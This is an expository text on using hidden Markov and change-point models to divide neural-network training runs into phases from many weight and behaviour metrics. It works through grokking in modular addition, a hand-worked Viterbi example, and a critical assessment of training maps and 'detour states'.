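# Latent-state and change-point models for detecting phases from many training metrics

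## Checkpoints, metrics and what counts as a phase

Latent-state models and change-point models are statistical methods that divide a series of measurements into fairly uniform stretches. Machine-learning researchers apply them to the training of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. The weights change in many small steps during training, and researchers can record dozens of quantities along the way, such as the size of the weights or the share of test questions the network gets right. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats each measurement as the product of an unseen state, while a change-point model searches for times when the distribution of the data changes. Either model analyses these records together and divides training into a handful of phases.

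A latent-state model can reduce a run of 143,000 steps to perhaps five labelled stretches, which lets a researcher compare runs quickly. But a model with five states will usually assign steps to all five, whatever happened inside the network. The credibility of the phases depends on the measurements used to find them and on how "phase" is defined.

### Steps, checkpoints and seeds

At each training step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, and the program shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. The weights at steps between checkpoints aren't saved, so the spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change afterwards.

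For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models (networks that predict the next word or word fragment of a text) and kept 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. An event at step 300 therefore falls between checkpoints 256 steps apart, and an event at step 100,300 between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

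A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed gives a different run. The *PolyPythias* suite has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In that suite, the seed also changes the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

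### Metrics of weights and metrics of behaviour

A metric is a number that researchers compute at every checkpoint, and a trajectory is the sequence of metric values over one run. With 14 metrics and 154 checkpoints, a trajectory is a table of 14 columns and 154 rows.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted HMMs to 14 metrics computed from the weights alone. Nine describe how the weights are distributed: the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), the ratio of the two, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases (the constants that each layer adds). The other five describe what a layer's weight matrix does to its input. One is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

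Other metrics measure behaviour. They include the loss, accuracy on examples not used in training, and benchmark scores. A benchmark score is easy to interpret, but only for the skill that the benchmark tests, and it takes more work to obtain. Van der Wal and colleagues computed theirs only every 10,000 steps from step 3,000 onwards. Weight metrics can be computed without test data or a guess about what the network is learning, but we can't tell from a falling L2 norm alone what the network has learned to do.

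Metrics come in different units, and an HMM is sensitive to scale, so Hu and colleagues convert each metric to z-scores, which measure a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For example, if a run's weight norm averages 50 with a standard deviation of 4, a norm of 42 has a z-score of −2. They calculate the mean and standard deviation separately for each seed, over the run itself (at most its first 1,000 checkpoints). As a result, a run whose norm falls from 60 to 40 looks identical after the conversion to one whose norm falls from 90 to 70 along the same curve. A metric that drifts steadily also has extreme z-scores at both ends of the run, simply because its values there are farthest from the mean.

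### Grokking in modular addition

The running example from here on is a small arithmetic task. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum modulo 113, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of these pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was also one epoch, or pass through the training data. The network soon memorised the training pairs, reaching 100% accuracy on them, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This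 long delay between memorising and generalising is called grokking.

Grokking in this task is unusually useful because Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's algorithm. The network maps each number to an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. For inputs a and b and each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at five frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. They do not all peak together for any wrong answer, so the right answer gets the highest score.

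Knowing the five frequencies made it possible to measure the algorithm's progress at earlier checkpoints. One metric, the excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the five frequencies from the network's output. Memorised answers survive this deletion because they are spread over many frequencies, but answers from the rotation algorithm do not. A second metric, the restricted loss, is the loss after deleting nearly everything except the five frequencies.

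Using these curves, they divided the run into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank, while training loss and test loss stayed flat. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply. They attribute the shrinking to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. The generalising algorithm was already in place by the time the test loss fell, and only the memorised answers remained to be removed.

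### What a loss curve leaves out

The training and test losses of this run show the early memorisation and then no further change until about epoch 9,400, although the network was building its algorithm for 8,000 of those epochs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the visible jump in grokking as a delayed readout of a slow internal change.

Averaging can hide abrupt changes in a language model's loss. If a thousand skills each arrived abruptly but at different times, each would lower the total loss slightly, and the total would follow a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, give evidence that something like this happens. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped individual predictions whose losses fell at the same time. The groups matched digit positions.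 When they also split each loss change by direction of movement in weight space, they recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the undivided loss curves had hidden. A flat stretch of the total loss is therefore not evidence that nothing changed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A visible bump in a training curve is also ambiguous, though *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced one to a real change of mechanism. In a narrow window of training, transformers form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In the same window, the training loss shows a bump and the models become much better at using long contexts.

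Bumps can also come from the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, found long repeated sequences in many of the batches where the loss spiked. Filtering out such sequences made spikes rarer on average, but the same sequence could cause a spike under one data order and none after a reshuffle. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which replaying the batches from a spike, starting from other checkpoints, did not reproduce it. So spikes also depend on the state of the weights, and a spike may reflect numerical instability without any new skill. Automatic detectors find spikes but don't identify their cause. For example, the *K2-Horizon* (2026) report on another family of open models flags a spike wherever the z-score exceeds 5.

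Behaviour metrics can also mislead in the opposite way, by jumping when the network changes smoothly. If a five-word answer counts only when every word is right, raising the chance of each word from 50% to 90% lifts the score from 3% to 59%. Barez and colleagues accept that such scoring effects explain some reported jumps, but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and inside networks.

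All this argues for recording many metrics of different kinds, and for a method that reads them together.

### Three meanings of "phase"

The term "phase" comes from physics and applies only loosely to training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from Bahri and colleagues that training happens far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. The literature on training uses "phase" to mean at least three different things.

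A phase can be a segment chosen by a statistical model. Its boundary then means only that the model describes the data more economically with a cut at that checkpoint than without one. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* fits an HMM to the weight metrics of a modular-addition run, without access to the losses, and gets three segments that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The HMM succeeded in detecting a trace of the change in behaviour from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues also describe three phases, but they divide training differently, treating the plateau before generalisation as a separate phase. The two runs also differ in their settings, so finding three phases in both proves little.

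A phase can also be a condition that recurs across runs. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained language models on the same texts in four different orders and fitted one five-state HMM to all the orders together. The runs went through a shared sequence of states, and the order of the texts mainly changed how long they spent in each. Using a single HMM gives every run the same five states by design, so only the shared sequence is a finding. This recurrence rules out a quirk of one run but doesn't identify what the runs have in common, which could be something as ordinary as the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps.

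In the third and most ambitious sense, a phase is a distinct internal organisation of the network, meaning that it computes its answers by a different mechanism than before. Showing this requires examining the network's internals. When Nanda and colleagues deleted each of the five frequencies from the finished network's output, the loss rose significantly, and when they deleted nearly everything else, it fell by 70%. The new mechanism still grew gradually, so a phase in this sense need not begin abruptly.

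In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the training of a small language model into five stages before looking for changes in mechanism or behaviour within each one. They set the boundaries at the plateaus of a single curve, an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without changing the loss. In the first stage the model learned which word tends to follow which, in the second it learned longer common sequences, and in the third and fourth it assembled the two parts of the induction mechanism. They found no significant change in the fifth, but acknowledge that their metrics may have missed one.

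Image classification provides the clearest evidence that the first meaning of "phase" does not imply the third. Hu and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet18, 40 times on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. Training was smooth and hardly depended on the seed. The HMM nevertheless divided it into several states, and all 40 runs passed through them in the same order, with the L1 and L2 norms rising at every transition. A model whose states each have a fixed mean can only represent a steady rise as a series of steps, even if the network is changing in the same way throughout. These segments are convenient and recur in every run, so they count as phases under the first two meanings. Nothing in the metrics indicates that the network reorganised itself at any of the transitions.

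Any set of phases that a model extracts from training metrics raises two questions. The first is whether the boundaries are robust, meaning that they would fall at about the same checkpoints with another seed, number of states or choice of metrics. The second is whether a boundary on which many metrics agree deserves more trust than a bend in one curve. It does if the metrics vary independently, because a dozen such metrics would seldom turn at the same checkpoint by accident. But the 14 weight metrics of Hu and colleagues all come from the same weights, and some constrain each other directly. For example, a matrix's spectral norm cannot exceed its L2 norm. When weight decay shrinks the weights, many of the 14 curves can bend at once for that single reason.

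## How a hidden Markov model turns many metrics into states

A hidden Markov model combines metrics by treating all the values at one checkpoint as a single point. With 14 metrics, each checkpoint is a point in a 14-dimensional space, and a run is a sequence of these points. Each latent state has a probability distribution that describes where its checkpoints tend to fall in that space. Fitting the model means finding the distributions for a few states, and the probabilities of moving between those states, that make the recorded runs as probable as possible. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, trace the method to Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton in the 1960s. It later became a standard tool in speech recognition.

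### The parts of the model

For training metrics, researchers use the Gaussian HMM, in which every cloud is a bell curve in many dimensions. Let z stand for the list of metric values at a checkpoint. The model then has four sets of parameters:

- π(k) is the probability that a run starts in state k.
- a(j→k) is the probability that a run in state j at one checkpoint is in state k at the next. These numbers form the transition matrix, and each row of it adds up to 1.
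- μₖ is the mean of state k, a list with one value per metric that marks the centre of the cloud.
- Cₖ is the covariance matrix of state k. It records how far each metric spreads around its mean and how strongly each pair of metrics varies together.

In state k, the values z have the probability density

b(z | k) = c · |Cₖ|^(−½) · exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)),

where |Cₖ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix and c is a constant that depends only on the number of metrics. The product inside the exponential is a squared distance from the centre of the cloud, measured in units of the cloud's own spread. A deviation of 0.5 therefore counts heavily for a metric that hardly varies within the state, and lightly for one that varies a lot.

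The probability of a whole run, together with one particular sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, is a product:

π(s₁) · b(z₁ | s₁) · a(s₁→s₂) · b(z₂ | s₂) · a(s₂→s₃) · b(z₃ | s₃) · …

With six states, 14 metrics and full covariance matrices, there are 749 free numbers to estimate, and 630 of them are variances and covariances.

### What the model assumes

The simple product is correct only if the next state depends on the present state and nothing earlier. A run that has just entered state 2 must therefore have the same chance of leaving as a run that has been there for 50 checkpoints. If that chance is 10% per checkpoint, the average stay is ten checkpoints, but the most common length of stay is one. The transition matrix also stays the same throughout training, and it applies once per checkpoint, regardless of how many training steps separate one checkpoint from the next. In the *PolyPythias*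 suite, going from step 256 to step 512 counts as one transition, and so does going from step 100,000 to step 101,000.

The product also requires that, given the state, the metrics at one checkpoint are independent of those at all others. This is far from true in training runs, because the weights at each checkpoint are the previous weights plus small changes. If a run's norm is slightly above the mean of its state, it will probably still be above it five checkpoints later. The model counts each of those checkpoints as separate evidence, so its probabilities tend to be too confident.

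Finally, each state has a constant mean, so the model can only represent a steady drift as a series of states, as it does on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues list these restrictions as a limitation and expect a more flexible model to capture more of what happens in training.

### Decoding four checkpoints by hand

Decoding means finding the most probable sequence of states for a given run. A small example with invented numbers has two states and two metrics, the L2 norm and the spectral norm, both expressed as z-scores. Both metrics have a mean of +1 in the "high" state and −1 in the "low" state. Within each state, the metrics are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A run starts in the high state with probability 0.9. At each later checkpoint, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1.

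Since both clouds have the same spread, the factors in front of the exponential cancel when paths are compared. This leaves a match score of exp(−½ × squared distance from the centre), which equals 1 at the centre. At checkpoint 2, for example, the L2 norm is −1.0 and the spectral norm is 0.5. The squared distance from the high centre is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, so the match score is 0.119. The squared distance from the low centre is 0² + 1.5² = 2.25, so the match score is 0.325.

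| Checkpoint | L2 norm | Spectral norm | Match to high | Match to low | Best path ending in high | Best path ending in low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.9000 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.0967 (from high) | 0.0292 (from high) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.0678 (from high) | 0.0028 (from low) |
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.0011 (from high) | 0.0068 (from high) |

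The Viterbi algorithm fills the last two columns from top to bottom. At checkpoint 1, each entry is the starting probability times the match. For each later entry, the algorithm multiplies each previous state's best score by the transition probability, keeps the larger product and multiplies it by the match. For the low state at checkpoint 3, the path from high gives 0.0967 × 0.1 = 0.0097 and the path from low gives 0.0292 × 0.9 = 0.0263. The algorithm keeps 0.0263, multiplies it by the match of 0.105 to get 0.0028, and records that the path came from low.

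We find the most likely state sequence by working backwards from the last checkpoint. At checkpoint 4, the low state has the higher score, 0.0068 against 0.0011 for the high state. Tracing its best path back gives the high state at checkpoints 3, 2 and 1. The decoded sequence is therefore high, high, high, low, with one boundary between checkpoints 3 and 4.

Checkpoint 2, judged alone, fits the low state better by a factor of 2.7. But to enter the low state for only that checkpoint, the run would have to switch states twice, and each switch is nine times less probable than staying. Together, the two switches make the path less probable by a factor of 81, which outweighs the better fit. This is how an HMM smooths over brief dips that a method without memory would label as a separate phase.

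The boundary depends on which metrics are included. With the L2 norm alone and everything else unchanged, the best sequence is high, low, low, low, so the boundary falls after checkpoint 1 instead of checkpoint 3. Adding the spectral norm delays the switch because that norm is still high at checkpoint 2.

The covariance matrix determines how much evidence a second metric adds. At checkpoint 1, the L2 norm alone gives odds of about 7 to 1 for the high state over the low state. Two uncorrelated metrics give odds of 55 to 1, whereas two metrics with a correlation of 0.9 within each state would give only 8 to 1. With a full covariance matrix, near-copies therefore add little evidence, which is an advantage over counting how many curves bend. But this discount depends entirely on how the metrics scatter within a state. If weight decay lowers both means at the same boundary while the scatter around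 them is independent, both metrics count in full, even though a single cause moved them.

### Summing over paths and fitting the parameters

The forward algorithm uses the same table but adds the values from the possible previous states instead of keeping only the better one. Its last row adds up to 0.0116, the total over all 16 possible sequences (without the constant factors). This total is the likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for the run. The algorithm saves little work with 16 sequences, but six states and 154 checkpoints give about 10¹²⁰ sequences, and it considers only 36 transitions at each checkpoint.

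The Viterbi path's score of 0.0068 is 58% of the total, 0.0116, and the sequence high, low, low, low has another 21%. A plot of the Viterbi path shows a clean boundary after checkpoint 3 but leaves out the 42% that belongs to other sequences.

So far the parameters have been given, but in practice they are unknown. The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates them from the metrics by alternating two steps. It starts with a guess at all the parameters and uses it to calculate the probability of each state at each checkpoint, given the metrics from the whole run. This calculation combines the forward pass with a backward pass, which starts at the last checkpoint and computes the probability of the later metrics given each state. In the example, checkpoint 2 has a 76% probability of being in the high state and 24% of being in the low state.

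The algorithm then updates the parameters as if these probabilities were fractional memberships. If γₜ(k) is the probability of state k at checkpoint t, the new mean of state k is a weighted average:

μₖ = Σₜ γₜ(k) zₜ / Σₜ γₜ(k)

The new covariance matrix is the weighted average spread around that mean. The new transition probability a(j→k) is the expected number of moves from j to k, divided by the expected number of checkpoints, excluding the last, at which the run was in j. In the example, one update lowers the high state's mean L2 norm from 1 to about 0.2, because checkpoint 2, whose norm is −1, has a three-quarters probability of being in the high state. The two steps then repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

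Bilmes (1998), in *A Gentle Tutorial of the EM Algorithm*, gives the version for several sequences, which sums over the checkpoints of all of them. Pooling the runs this way gives them one set of states, so "state 2" means the same region of metric space in every seed. Bilmes also states that no iteration lowers the likelihood, but that the algorithm is only certain to reach a local maximum, meaning a solution that small adjustments can't improve. This is its main weakness, because a quite different set of states may fit better.

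Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting guess is very important in practice, and builders of speech recognisers often fix by hand which transitions are possible. A researcher who studies training has no such knowledge to use. Two analysts with the same metrics but different starting guesses can find different phases, so a boundary must at least appear from several starting guesses to be taken seriously.

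### From 40 runs to a training map

Hu and colleagues reduced each checkpoint to 14 metrics because they couldn't fit an HMM to the weights directly. For a network with a million weights, a single covariance matrix would have about 500 billion distinct entries. They averaged most of the layer-based metrics over the network's weight matrices so that networks of different depths are comparable.

The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm measures sparsity, which is how much a few weights dominate the rest. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and 100 if 10,000 weights all have the same size. The five metrics that describe what a layer does to its input are mostly computed from singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The other four metrics are the mean of the singular values, their variance, the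 trace (the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries) and the ratio of the trace to the spectral norm.

Hu and colleagues know that these metrics overlap, and they recommend a varied set so that the HMM can take account of interactions between them. They leave out the embedding matrices, which turn each input symbol into a list of numbers, because they are interested in how the network's function changes. This is a significant omission for modular addition, since the embedding matrices are where the network has to learn how to represent the 113 numbers.

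For each small task, they trained the network with 40 seeds, computed the metrics at every checkpoint and converted them to z-scores within each run. They fitted the HMM to 32 of the runs (80%) with the Baum-Welch algorithm and used the other eight to choose the number of states by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes each parameter. This gave six states for modular addition, sparse parities and MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), and five for the CIFAR-100 images.

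A fitted HMM usually gives some probability to many transitions that never happen. Hu and colleagues therefore decode the runs and set to zero every transition that appears in none of the decoded sequences. The resulting diagram, called the training map, has one circle per state and one arrow per transition that appears in the decoded runs. Because a single run is enough to keep an arrow, the number of runs that made each transition matters as much as whether the arrow is there.

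### Which metrics define a state

Each arrow on the map carries a label listing three metrics and their changes. The size of each change is the difference between the two state means, μₖ − μⱼ. To choose the three metrics, Hu and colleagues calculate how strongly a small change in each one would alter the probability of the new state. The probability in question is p(sₜ = k | z₁…zₜ), based on all the metrics up to checkpoint t, and the measure of influence is the absolute value of the derivative of its logarithm:

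| Cₖ⁻¹(μₖ − zₜ) − Σₕ p(sₜ = h | z₁…zₜ) Cₕ⁻¹(μₕ − zₜ) |

The formula follows from splitting the log probability into three parts. The term before the minus sign comes from the log density of zₜ in state k, and gives the direction and strength of the pull towards the centre of that state. The part that depends on earlier checkpoints doesn't change with zₜ, so it contributes nothing. The sum comes from the total probability of the data, and is the average pull of all the states, each weighted by its probability. The result is 14 numbers, one per metric, which Hu and colleagues average over runs.

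If the model is certain the run is in state k, the sum reduces to the pull of state k, so the two terms cancel and every metric scores zero. In the worked example, both metrics score 0.004 at checkpoint 1, where the high state has a probability of 99.8%, and 0.47 at checkpoint 2, where it has a probability of 76%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the checkpoints where the model was uncertain about the state. A metric can rank high because it distinguishes the states at those checkpoints, even if another metric changed more.

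An earlier version of the work used a different method to compute importance, which gave incorrect results. A reader, Nguyen Hung Quang, reported the error, and Quang and Khoa Doan suggested using the derivative instead. Comparing the published version with an older workshop poster by Hu, Chen and colleagues, *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, shows the effect of the correction. For modular addition, the L2 norm ranks first in the poster on all three arrows out of the starting state. In the published version, the variance of the weights ranks first on one of these arrows, and the mean singular value replaces the L1/L2 ratio in third place on another. The changes in the L2 norm and the number of runs per arrow are the same in both.

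The error therefore affected which metrics the labels emphasise, but not the states or the paths. Such rankings of metrics are fragile even with the right formula, because the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the variance of the weights rise and fall together. Small changes in the estimated covariance can reverse the order of metrics that are nearly interchangeable.

### Several routes through modular addition

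Hu and colleagues replicated the modular addition set-up of Nanda and colleagues with 40 seeds, but used batches of 2,048 pairs, so one epoch took about two steps instead of one. Every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3, but the runs took different paths between them. The state numbers are arbitrary labels. The table gives the three ways out of state 1, with the L2 change in standard deviations and the mean epoch at which accuracy on held-out pairs passed 90%.

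| Transition out of state 1 | Featured path | Runs | Change in L2 norm | Mean convergence epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 | −1.68 | 1,810 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 | −0.59 | 2,950 |
| 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 | −2.08 | 5,450 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a "just-right" drop in the L2 norm goes with the fastest generalisation, and that smaller and larger drops go with slower generalisation. But the state means put every run that reaches state 3 at the same level, 1.68 below state 1, whatever path it took. Runs on the common path get there more slowly, dropping by 0.59, staying in state 2 for a while and then dropping by another 1.09. The slowest runs go through state 5, falling by 2.08, rising by 1.49 on entering state 2 and then falling by 1.09. All these figures are relative to each run's own mean and spread, so they don't establish that the runs shared any particular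 weight norm.

The four runs through state 5 took three times as long as the two direct ones, but the "just-right" case consists of only two runs. The map also shows only that certain drops precede early or late generalisation. Something else, such as a lucky set of initial weights, could cause both the drops and the timing. Hu and colleagues then use a regression to test the link between states and convergence time, and they alter the network's architecture to see whether the slow routes disappear.

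The map also has no boundary at memorisation, since the training loss falls almost to zero while the run is still in state 1. The HMM instead divides up the movement of the weights after memorisation. This is consistent with the account of Nanda and colleagues, in which the generalising algorithm develops while the losses are flat, but it does not establish that account, because none of the 14 weight metrics measures the algorithm itself.

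In 2025, Michael Hu, Naomi Saphra and two colleagues returned to modular addition in the ICLR Blogposts tutorial. Its HMM found the three phases in the weight metrics of a single 500-epoch run, which trained on 80% of the pairs, compared with 30% in the earlier experiment. The tutorial also uses principal component analysis to plot the same run's losses on individual held-out examples in two dimensions. The resulting curve changes direction exactly when the validation loss falls sharply.

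Two methods with different inputs, one using weights and the other losses, both detect the onset of generalisation. This is better evidence for the transition than agreement among 14 weight metrics. But it still comes from a single run of a task that the tutorial uses because its transition is so obvious. The tutorial presents the task as a minimum test, since a method that missed this transition would be unlikely to catch subtler ones. The number of phases also depends on more than the task, since modular addition produced six states over 40 runs in one set-up and three in a single run of another.

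### A fork that rests on one run

In the sparse parities task, a small network receives 40 bits and has to learn a rule that depends on only three of them. The difficulty is in identifying those three. The network also groks on this task, memorising its 1,000 training examples before it generalises. Slow and fast runs take different paths at the start of the training map. Slow runs go from state 2 to state 0 and then to state 5, while fast runs go directly from state 2 to state 5. The L2 norm rises by 0.11 standard deviations in the transition from state 2 to state 0 and falls by 0.19 in the transition from state 2 to state 5.

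Hu and colleagues interpret this as a second case in which an early change in the L2 norm accompanies the speed of generalisation. The run counts weaken that interpretation considerably, because 39 of the 40 runs in this task took the slow route through state 0 and only one took the fast route that skips it. One run isn't enough to determine which of its peculiarities made it fast. The L2 changes are also small compared with those in modular addition, and the L1 norm, which ranks first for the transition into state 0, falls by 0.61.

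Rare runs like this are a reason to use many seeds, as Hu and colleagues argue. If they had trained only ten of the 40 seeds, chosen at random, they would have had a 75% chance of missing the fast run, and without that run the map would have had no fork at this point.

### Single paths in image classification

Within each of the two image tasks, all runs followed the same path through the states and differed only in how long they spent in each one. The CIFAR-100 runs visited the states in the order 4, 1, 3, 2, 0. The MNIST result comes from 40 runs of a simple network. Hu and colleagues note that the transitions closely resemble each other.

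The sizes of the changes suggest why. If a metric rises in a straight line during training, its z-scores run from −1.73 to +1.73, whatever its original units. Five equal segments of that line have means 0.69 apart, and six have means 0.58 apart. On CIFAR-100, with five states, the leading metrics change by between 0.56 and 0.82 at each transition. On MNIST, with six states, the reported changes are between 0.46 and 0.70. An HMM would produce changes of about this size from a steady rise with no phases.

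The modular-addition map doesn't fit this pattern. Its runs take different routes, and some reverse direction, which could not result from dividing a single straight line.

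## Detour states and slow convergence

On the modular-addition map, runs that go straight from state 1 to state 3 generalise in a third of the time taken by runs that pass through state 5. Hu and colleagues call an optional state associated with slow training a detour state, and in places they write that such states slow convergence. Their evidence is a regression relating convergence time to the time spent in each state, and experiments that make forks in the map appear or disappear.

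Seeds also affect speed in much larger networks. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared image-generation models that differed only in their seed. For the largest model, the best seed reached in 1 million steps the image quality that the worst seed reached in 2 million. For the smaller models, the worst seed needed as little as 1.25 times as many steps as the best. If an early state reliably marked the slow runs, researchers could stop them and save computing time.

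### The definition

A latent state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- It has a positive coefficient in a linear regression that predicts a run's convergence time from the share of checkpoints the run spends in each state.

In the first version of their paper, from August 2023, Hu and colleagues required only that some runs skip a state for it to count as a detour. The published version adds that these runs must converge. Without this condition, a later state could be classed as optional just because some runs stalled before reaching it.

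Neither condition requires a detour state to be unusual. In modular addition, 38 of the 40 runs pass through state 2, and in sparse parities 39 of 40 pass through state 0, yet both count as detour states. The detour is the usual route in both tasks, and only the remaining one or two runs take a shortcut.

### Predicting convergence time from state shares

Hu and colleagues define convergence time as the time when accuracy on held-out examples first passes a threshold slightly below the best accuracy for the task. The threshold is 90% for modular addition and sparse parities, 97% for MNIST and 60% for CIFAR-100.

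The predictors come from the decoded state sequence of each run. If a run has 100 checkpoints, with 30 in state 1, 50 in state 2 and 20 in state 3, its shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Hu and colleagues call this a "bag of states", because it keeps the amount of time in each state and discards the order. With qₖ for the share of state k, the regression is

convergence time = β₀ + β₁q₁ + β₂q₂ + β₃q₃ + …

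where β₀ is the intercept, a constant that the regression may or may not include.

The regression was run on the four small tasks and on two altered versions, a "stabilised" modular addition and a "destabilised" CIFAR-100. R² is the fraction of the variance in convergence time that the regression accounts for.

| Setting | States | R² | R² expected from irrelevant predictors | Trajectory dissimilarity | Map forks |
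|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 0.977 | 0.128 | 0.496 | yes |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 0.961 | 0.128 | 0.183 | yes |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 0.905 | 0.103 | 0.806 | yes |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 0.514 | 0.051 | 0.038 | no |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.028 | no |
| MNIST | 6 | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.063 | no |

The regression identifies states 2 and 5 as detour states in modular addition, state 0 in sparse parities and state 1 in destabilised CIFAR-100. The other three settings have none, because every run visits every state.

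### How much chance alone would explain

Any regression explains some variance, even if its predictors are unrelated to the outcome. If we shuffle the convergence times among the runs at random, we destroy any real link to the states, but the average R² over all possible shuffles is still p/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs and p is the number of free predictors. Each run's shares of the six states add up to 1, so only five of them are free predictors. With 40 runs, the baseline R² is therefore 5/39, or 0.128.

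By this measure the CIFAR-100 and MNIST results are indistinguishable from chance, which is consistent with the reported p-values of 0.469 and 0.611. In their earlier workshop poster, Hu and colleagues reported an R² of 0.154 for MNIST, three times the published figure. A difference of that size is unremarkable, because with six states about one shuffle in twenty would give an R² above 0.27. All runs on these tasks converged at nearly the same time, which left little variance to explain, so a low R² isn't a failure of the HMM.

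The four other results are far above the yardstick. The most informative is stabilised modular addition, where the shares account for half of the variance in convergence time even though the map has no fork and no detour state. The regression can therefore show a strong relationship even when every run takes the same route.

The sparse parities results support the same conclusion. All but one of the runs left state 2 by the same route, so the choice of route can only distinguish that run from the other 39. Unless that run was extraordinarily fast, most of the R² of 0.961 must come from how long the runs stayed in their states.

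### Measuring how much runs differ

Trajectory dissimilarity measures how differently runs of the same task divide their time among the states. It is the Wasserstein distance between two runs' state shares, averaged over all pairs of runs. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where the work of moving a share is its size times the distance it moves.

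The measure therefore needs a distance between states, which Hu and colleagues don't specify. If every pair of states is one unit apart, the distance between two runs is the share of time they allocate differently among the states. A run that splits its time 0.5 and 0.5 between two states would be 0.3 from one that splits it 0.2 and 0.8. The 0.806 for destabilised CIFAR-100 would then mean that two typical runs have less than a fifth of their time in common.

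If the calculation treats the state numbers as positions on a line, a move from state 0 to state 5 counts five times as much as a move from state 0 to state 1. That would be arbitrary because, according to the *Step By Step Guide* to a software package for the method, the numbers are labels with no underlying meaning. All three forked maps have higher dissimilarity than the three linear ones, but the gap between sparse parities (0.183) and MNIST (0.063) is small enough that a different numbering could close it.

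### Why the sign of a coefficient is ambiguous

Whether a state counts as a detour state depends on the sign of a single coefficient. The table lists the published coefficients, and the state numbers in different columns are unrelated.

| State | Modular addition | Sparse parities | CIFAR-100, destabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.77 (detour) | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 (start) | 0.41 | 1.20 (detour) |
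| 2 | 1.19 (detour) | 0.98 (start) | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 1.91 (start) |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.95 (detour) | 1.13 | – |

Because the shares add up to 1, we can subtract any constant from all the coefficients and add it to the intercept without changing the prediction for any run or the R². In modular addition, subtracting 1 changes the coefficient for state 1 from 0.98 to −0.02, state 2 from 1.19 to 0.19 and state 5 from 0.95 to −0.05. State 5, which lies on the slowest route, is then no longer a detour state, and we can't tell from the data which version is right.

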